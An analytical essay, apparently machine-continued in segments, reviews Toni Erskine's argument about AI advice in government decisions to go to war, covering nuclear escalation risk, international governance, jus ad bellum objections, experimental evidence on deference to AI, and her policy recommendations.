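Erskine takes one existential danger seriously now. She and Miller accept that current AI could contribute to a nuclear war. Nuclear weapons are already destructive enough, so AI would only have to influence the decision to use them. It would not have to be more intelligent than people or have its own aims.

Erskine and Miller describe three ways this could happen. In the most direct, a state lets a machine decide, which could in principle strengthen deterrence by making retaliation more certain. The United States, Britain and France have pledged not to allow this, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control.

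AI could also advise the human who decides. The usual safeguard is to keep a "human in the loop", so that no action follows unless a person initiates it. Erskine and Miller worry that this person would merely endorse the AI's outputs, and they also ask whether there would be only one loop. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, many of them rivals, and each could develop its own AI systems. In a crisis, a president might receive several conflicting assessments, or a single recommendation reduced to what they have in common. Conflicting assessments might at least make the uncertainty visible, but a president with only minutes to decide could pick the one that confirmed an existing suspicion.

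The other possibility is that AI affects a leader's decision without advising them. Nuclear states deter attack partly by hiding missiles on submarines and mobile launchers, so that enough would survive to retaliate. Persistent surveillance, fast image analysis and better ocean sensing could make those missiles easier to find, and a leader who expected to lose them would have a reason to fire first. Erskine and Miller think AI is unlikely to make a disarming strike possible for the foreseeable future, but that leaders' doubts about whether AI could do so could be destabilising on their own.

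In Erskine's policy report, Benjamin Zala suggests that the effect could also go the other way, because pattern recognition could make a state more confident that its forces would survive an attack and so less tempted to strike early. He would limit what governments do with AI-assisted warning data, giving priority to tasks such as planning evasive manoeuvres and checking compliance with arms control agreements. He also wants risk assessments to cover the early-warning work of allies without nuclear weapons. Luba Zatsepina is more worried in the same report, because she expects nuclear states to compete over AI in their command systems and so become less predictable to one another.

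This exception makes Erskine's disagreement with existential-risk advocates smaller than it appears in her lecture. Anyone who cares mainly about human extinction has a good reason to care about the use of AI in decisions to go to war, if the state using it has nuclear weapons or might fight a state that does.

### Have governments neglected the war-room?

Erskine and Miller say that limits on AI in resort-to-force decisions have "rarely even made it onto the negotiating table". The record up to 2023 supports them. The UN's group of government experts on autonomous weapons and that year's General Assembly resolution 78/241 both deal with weapons. The United States also led the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which 51 countries had signed by November 2023. Erskine and Miller point out that even this declaration discusses military AI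 in terms of weapons systems, and that its call for states to comply with international law specifies the law on how to fight.

They offer several explanations. Advice to a cabinet does not look like part of the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. The same software also has innocent civilian uses. National security deliberations are secret, and governments are unlikely to welcome outside rules about how they make decisions. They do not list fear of superintelligence as an explanation, and the diplomatic record gives little reason to add it, since diplomats concentrated on killer robots.

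Matters had improved somewhat by September 2024, when 61 states supported a "Blueprint for Action" at a summit in Seoul. It lists miscalculation, escalation and a "lowering threshold of conflict" among the risks of military AI, and refers to the UN Charter as well as the law on how wars are fought. It also calls for human control over all actions critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. The document is not binding, and most of it still concerns combat.

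That December the General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/239, which asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". Erskine's team submitted its recommendations, and the Secretary-General's report of June 2025 summarised them. "Neglected" therefore described the subject better in 2023 than it does now. Still, a report that collects opinions does not limit what any government may do. The Geneva conference of November 2026 is also discouraging. If most states want rules on visible weapons but cannot start negotiations, rules on confidential advice will probably be harder to agree on.

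Scholars had not completely neglected AI's role in the resort to force either. Erskine and Miller credit Deeks and her co-authors, Wong and colleagues (2020), and Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) as pioneers on the subject. Philosophers had also raised jus ad bellum objections to killer robots much earlier, although their concern was different from Erskine's.

### Cheaper wars and bad advice

Peter Asaro wrote in 2008 that robotic soldiers could "make it easier for leaders to take an unwilling nation into war". Heather Roff applied the proportionality principle to autonomous weapons in 2015. Noel Sharkey worried that leaders would have less reason to avoid a war if they expected fewer body bags to come home. Common Dreams' *'Risks Have Intensified'* (2026), a report on the joint appeal by the UN and the Red Cross, still includes a warning against weapons that "make it easier to wage war".

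Blanchard and Taddeo (2022), in *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum*, reply that such objections misuse the principles. On proportionality, they argue that nobody can calculate how a weapon will affect the number and severity of future wars, when the harm from even one war is so hard to predict. People also confuse proportionality, which here concerns a whole war, with precision, which is a property of a weapon. New weapons also change what war is, as nuclear weapons and drones did, so counting wars before and after killer robots would not compare the same kind of thing.

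Blanchard and Taddeo reply that, under the principle of last resort, a war is unjust if the government has not properly tried the peaceful alternatives, however easy the war was to wage. They blame leaders who ignore the principle, and they treat whether leaders will ignore it as an empirical question. They add that none of this makes autonomous weapons acceptable, and that the feared increase in wars could still happen.

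Blanchard and Taddeo are right that cheap weapons do not change what last resort requires, but this is a less satisfying reply to the practical worry. If a weapon makes leaders more likely to break a moral rule, that is a reason to restrict the weapon, even though the leaders are to blame. Blanchard and Taddeo also concede that technology can influence how people judge whether they have reached the last resort. They mention NATO's bombing of Kosovo, where commanders kept aircraft high to protect their crews and critics argued that the war was not a last resort. That concession leaves room for Erskine's concern about this kind of judgement.

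Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government values winning a war at 100 and expects the war to do it 50 units of harm whether it wins or loses. It puts its chance of winning at 40%, so the expected gain is 40 and it stays at peace. If autonomous weapons cut the expected harm to 30, war becomes attractive. War also becomes attractive if the expected harm stays at 50 but a decision-support system leads the cabinet to believe that its chance of winning is 60%, which raises the expected gain to 60.

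The weapons reduced the losses the country would actually suffer, so even a well-informed cabinet would be tempted to go to war, whereas the advice changed only what the cabinet believed. If 60% was the better estimate, the software improved the cabinet's forecast, but if 40% was right all along, the government has started a war that fails its own test. The calculation doesn't show that the war is just in either case, because it leaves out the other side's dead, whom proportionality has to count. A ban on autonomous weapons would restore the higher losses but wouldn't correct a bad forecast. The two problems could also make each other worse, since software that counted only a country's own likely casualties would estimate even lower losses for a war fought by machines.

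## Objections to Erskine's argument, and the evidence

A lawyer could accept everything Erskine predicts about AI advice and still see no reason to change the law on starting a war (jus ad bellum). Katie Johnston makes such a case in an article for International Law Studies' *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026) about the "armed attack" threshold, which a use of force must reach before its victim may defend itself under Article 51 of the UN Charter. The threshold depends on the scale and effects of the force, and Johnston points out that the definition contains no subjective element such as intention or fault. If missiles destroy a port, the victim has the same right to respond whether an admiral ordered the launch or a faulty program caused it. In Johnston's view, AI is a way of making decisions or supplying reasons for them, and jus ad bellum does not depend on how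 or why a state decided to use force.

Johnston applies this even to fully autonomous AI. She accepts that states will have to consider what "imminence" means when they use AI, as they do with any new weapons technology. She expects other rules, notably those for attributing acts to a state, to settle many of the remaining questions. She thinks lawyers should not change the jus ad bellum standards in anticipation of those questions.

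She is convincing about the threshold, because a country under missile attack can't inspect the attacker's computers, and its right to defend itself shouldn't depend on doing so. But Erskine is mainly worried about whether leaders will judge well and comply with the rules, and compliance can get worse even if the rules stay the same. Tax law, for example, doesn't depend on which software people use for their returns, but a program that exaggerated deductions would still lead many people to break the law.

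The quality of a government's decision also matters under other parts of the law. A state that claims self-defence must show that force was necessary and proportionate, given the information reasonably available at the time. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, thinks AI could make this standard more demanding, because states would have more information to consider. Software might forecast whether measures short of force would stop an attack, or whether an attacker is likely to strike again, much as some US courts use software to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.

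Like Deeks, Lubell and Murray, Roscini doubts that programmers could encode the two tests. He adds that AI can detect objects and link them to a context but cannot understand abstract concepts such as reasonableness. That claim is dated, because current language models can apply a vague legal test to a set of facts and argue for either side. They still can't settle which side is right, because lawyers disagree and there are few past cases to check the answer against.

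Roscini's warning about imminence is more useful. Some scholars have suggested that if AI predicts attacks better than people do, states should have more freedom to strike early. On this reasoning, if software predicted that an erratic head of state would eventually invade a neighbour, the neighbour could use force to remove that leader now. Roscini replies that forecasts are not certain, and that the further off an attack is, the more a state should try to prevent it peacefully. The second point is stronger because it would hold even if the software were never wrong.

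Deeks's work on state responsibility gives lawyers another reason to examine how a state reached its decision. If an honest and objectively reasonable mistake can excuse a state whose AI wrongly starts a conflict, a court would need to know how carefully the state had built and tested the system. In Erskine's policy report, Deeks recommends that states protect these systems from hacking and poisoned data, and write contracts that let the government see a supplier's training data and the system's limits. She also wants close allies to consider testing their systems against one another, and governments to be open about their reviews of AI errors. She thinks adversaries may forgive human error more readily than machine error, so states should hesitate to use systems that are no more accurate than people. Deeks calls the law in this area nascent, so these are proposals about what reasonable care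 should involve.

Johnston therefore has a good argument against rewriting the armed attack threshold for AI, but Erskine has not proposed that.

### Could AI improve the decision?

Erskine accepts that AI could help governments analyse and anticipate events. A fair assessment would compare AI with the people who make these decisions now, whose record is poor. Renic is sceptical of AI in the war-room, but he lists revenge, fear and frustration among the emotions that have driven states into reckless wars. He also says that belligerents have always overestimated their chances of victory. When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russian and Western experts widely expected it to win quickly.

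Karina Vold, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, thinks people overlook the benefits of AI that neither decides nor acts on its own. In her brief for Erskine's project, she describes systems that support memory, attention, planning, comprehension and self-control, and says they can give decision makers critical strategic advantages. An exhausted adviser might use one to recover a diplomatic option that colleagues had dropped two days earlier. But Vold wants governments to regulate and monitor these systems. A tool can become so much a part of how someone thinks that a change to it, or its sudden failure, impairs the person. She also warns of moral and cognitive atrophy, which is close to what Erskine fears.

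Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler make the most hopeful case in the project. They think AI could strengthen "security dilemma sensibility", a leader's openness to the possibility that an adversary is acting out of fear and that the leader's own actions helped cause that fear. Software might find patterns in a rival's behaviour that analysts missed. They explore this through thought experiments on the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that Soviet leaders may have feared was cover for an attack. Thought experiments can suggest a use for software but can't show how well it would work. Holmes and Wheeler also warn that relying too much on AI could depersonalise diplomacy, because trust often grows when leaders meet face to face.

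Roscini makes the opposite point with another episode from 1962. American depth charges were exploding near a Soviet submarine, and its commander wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. Another officer refused because he wasn't convinced that war had begun. Roscini wonders whether AI would have been as cautious as that officer. It might not have been, but the commander who wanted to fire was also human, and he would have benefited from any adviser, human or machine, who made him doubt that war had begun.

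Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) suggests that AI could also greatly reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation if its use in early-warning systems gave leaders more time. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, wants the US defence department to use language models to understand how a conflict might escalate. But he thinks the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits, so he and Erskine agree that humans should decide.

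Paul Scharre, an analyst of military AI, was much less hopeful. He told Breaking Defense (2025) that AI systems are "terrible at adapting to novelty" and would probably fail catastrophically in a nuclear crisis, since there have been no nuclear wars to train them on. Newer models cope with unfamiliar problems much better, so his general claim is out of date, but the lack of nuclear wars to learn from is still a problem.

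Supporters can point to Raven Sentry, an American tool for forecasting insurgent attacks in Afghanistan. It reached about 70% accuracy, according to Colonel Thomas Spahr, a US Army intelligence officer. If that means attacks followed about 70% of its warnings, it did far better than the hypothetical warning system whose alarms were right 15% of the time, probably because insurgents attacked far more often than states attack each other.

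The other prediction was about a war between states. Rhombus Power says its software foresaw Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine about four months in advance, with 80% certainty. This is a company's claim about its own product, and even if it is accurate, one correct prediction doesn't show how often the software gave false alarms. The US government also foresaw the invasion and warned of it publicly.

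Renic replies to such claims by asking what a leader would do with a better forecast. Success for Ukraine, for example, could mean retaking Crimea, recovering the land Russia has seized since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. A model could estimate the probability of each, but somebody would still have to choose which one is worth the deaths. Material strength is also easier to measure than morale, will or luck, so leaders who rely on software may give these too little weight.

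Renic's best example is Libya. NATO's military victory over Muammar Gaddafi's government in 2011 was never in doubt, and Renic supposes that a good AI system would have correctly predicted it. But Libya then collapsed politically, and slave markets later appeared on its coast. A defender of AI could fairly say that NATO should have asked the software about the aftermath too, though NATO's leaders could have asked their human advisers the same question. The difficulty was seeing that victory over Gaddafi was too narrow an aim, and a precise forecast of victory might have made that harder to see.

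Renic also doubts that AI could keep limited strikes from growing into wars. He worries about "action bias", the tendency to act when doing nothing would be wiser, and argues that working with fast software could make it a habit. He cites reports that Israeli personnel sometimes spent only 20 seconds on each target the Lavender system had marked. He admits that the parallel is imperfect. Those officers were working through a long list of targets in a war under way, whereas a cabinet considering a strike usually has hours or days. Renic's argument about escalation is therefore less well supported than his argument about success.

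### Do people defer to machines?

Erskine's argument depends partly on leaders trusting AI advice too much. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, gives some evidence that they may not. In October 2023 he surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which train the senior officers from whom the US draws its generals and admirals. The article's main text does not give the number of respondents. Each officer read nine scenarios in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology in a large war against a peer adversary, and rated their trust in the technology. The scenarios randomly varied nine features, including the technology's purpose and precision, how much control humans kept and how many civilians died.

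Lushenko put the trust ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. Trust was 0.31 lower when civilian deaths were at their highest level than at their lowest. Full autonomy reduced it by 0.09 compared with shared human-machine control. The highest precision raised it by 0.11 compared with the lowest, and international regulation raised it by about 0.09 compared with none. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Officers' trust in a technology did not increase when China or Russia had adopted it, whereas Erskine and Miller expect rivalry to push governments towards AI.

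These results count against the idea that senior officers accept whatever a computer recommends. They are weaker evidence about decisions to go to war, even though Lushenko presents the study as one of strategic decision making. The imagined war had already begun, and the officers knew the technology's results, including the number of deaths, whereas a cabinet has to judge advice before it knows the results. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, also warned that officers can approve systems they don't trust, so rivalry could still drive adoption.

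In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested behaviour instead of stated trust. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of their wings and tail. The cadets had seven or ten seconds for each aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst, some of it deliberately wrong, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from an earlier survey by Horowitz and Kahn, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries did the same task.

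In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9% for the public. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and AI background. Cadets were more likely to change their answer if the adviser, human or machine, was said to have been extensively tested.

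Kahn and colleagues also report a high rate of "algorithm aversion", with both groups rejecting correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is hard to interpret because the totals suggest that it covers every easy round with AI advice, including those in which the participant had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. But people can be wrong to distrust a machine. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

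The researchers suggest that military training may explain the cadets' better results, but say they can't prove it. The cadets took the test three years after the public did, and were better at identifying aircraft in the practice rounds. More importantly for Erskine, each participant gave an answer before receiving advice, and a picture on the screen showed whether the advice was right. A minister may see the software's assessment before forming a view, and will have no picture showing whether a neighbour intends to invade. Both differences would probably make it easier for ministers to defer to the software, so the experiment may understate how much a real cabinet would rely on AI. However, a cabinet also has longer than the participants' ten seconds and can argue about the advice, which would make it less likely to defer.

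Direct evidence from governments is missing. No public account seems to show a government relying on AI advice when it decided to use force in 2025 or 2026, though secrecy would make such a case hard to find. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used the Maven system to give senior commanders targeting information in minutes that had once taken hours or days. This helped the United States strike thousands of targets, but only after its leaders had decided to fight.

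### What accurate prediction would change

Erskine wants leaders to understand AI outputs as "data-driven guesses". The phrase is accurate but could mislead, because some guesses are very good. A weather forecast is a data-driven guess too, and people rightly rely on it because forecasters can check whether it rained on about 70% of the days when they gave a 70% chance of rain. Newer AI models can search documents, compare explanations and lay out their reasoning, so they may well guess better than a minister's staff. But nobody can check their forecasts of war against thousands of similar cases, so a leader has no good way to know how much better they are.

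Even if developers solved this problem, so that an invasion followed 80% of the time when software gave it an 80% chance, the risk of misplaced responsibility would remain and might grow. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with software that was consistently very accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. A president who had seen the system be right for five years would find it harder to overrule, but would be just as responsible for the war.

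If the forecasts were reliable, the risk of predicted permissibility would shrink, because leaders would no longer be too certain about the odds. But they could still treat a reliable 80% as if it showed that war was a last resort. Institutional atrophy would also remain a risk, because officials would get less practice at making their own assessments. That loss would matter most when circumstances changed and the software began to fail. Erskine's argument therefore depends less on AI being bad at prediction than her phrase suggests.

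### Erskine's recommendations

Erskine makes four recommendations in her own brief for the policy report, which discusses only misplaced responsibility and predicted permissibility.

| Recommendation | What it involves | Risk it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Educate decision makers | Teach leaders that the systems work by statistical inference and lack understanding and judgement | Both |
| Restate who is responsible | Say explicitly that AI advice neither moves nor dilutes the responsibility of leaders, executives and legislatures | Misplaced responsibility |
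| Design systems differently | Avoid making them seem human, and build in warnings about their limits and reminders of the user's responsibility | Misplaced responsibility |
| Adopt "supplementary responsibilities of restraint" | Add international norms on whether, when and how to use AI when judging whether to start a war | Both |

The evidence gives some support to education. However, in Horowitz and Kahn's earlier survey, over-reliance on AI followed a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. A minister who attends a one-hour briefing could become more confident in the software without getting better at judging it. West Point's more demanding approach builds AI into cadets' courses over several years.

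Warnings on a screen may not do much either. Kahn and colleagues report that the most effective designs make users think critically about an output and verify it independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A cabinet could copy the aircraft experiment by writing down its own estimate before seeing the software's. Restating who is responsible takes little effort and is worth doing, but leaders who already know they are responsible can still fail to question the advice.

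The proposed norms are the most ambitious of the recommendations, but also the least developed. They could, for example, forbid governments from citing an AI prediction as their only evidence that peaceful means had failed. This rule would be compatible with Johnston's argument, because it would govern how leaders use AI without changing the armed attack threshold.

None of the four is aimed at institutional atrophy, which Erskine and Davis added later. Other briefs in the report come closer to addressing it. Davis wants senior officers and intelligence specialists to remain the core decision makers, with regular training and assessment to maintain their expertise, and she would prohibit automating resort-to-force decisions. Deeks's reviews of AI errors would help a state learn from them. Renic recommends keeping some "slack" in the process, meaning time and people that look inefficient while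 the software is working well. A government that had cut its analysts because the software was usually right would have few people left to catch its errors.
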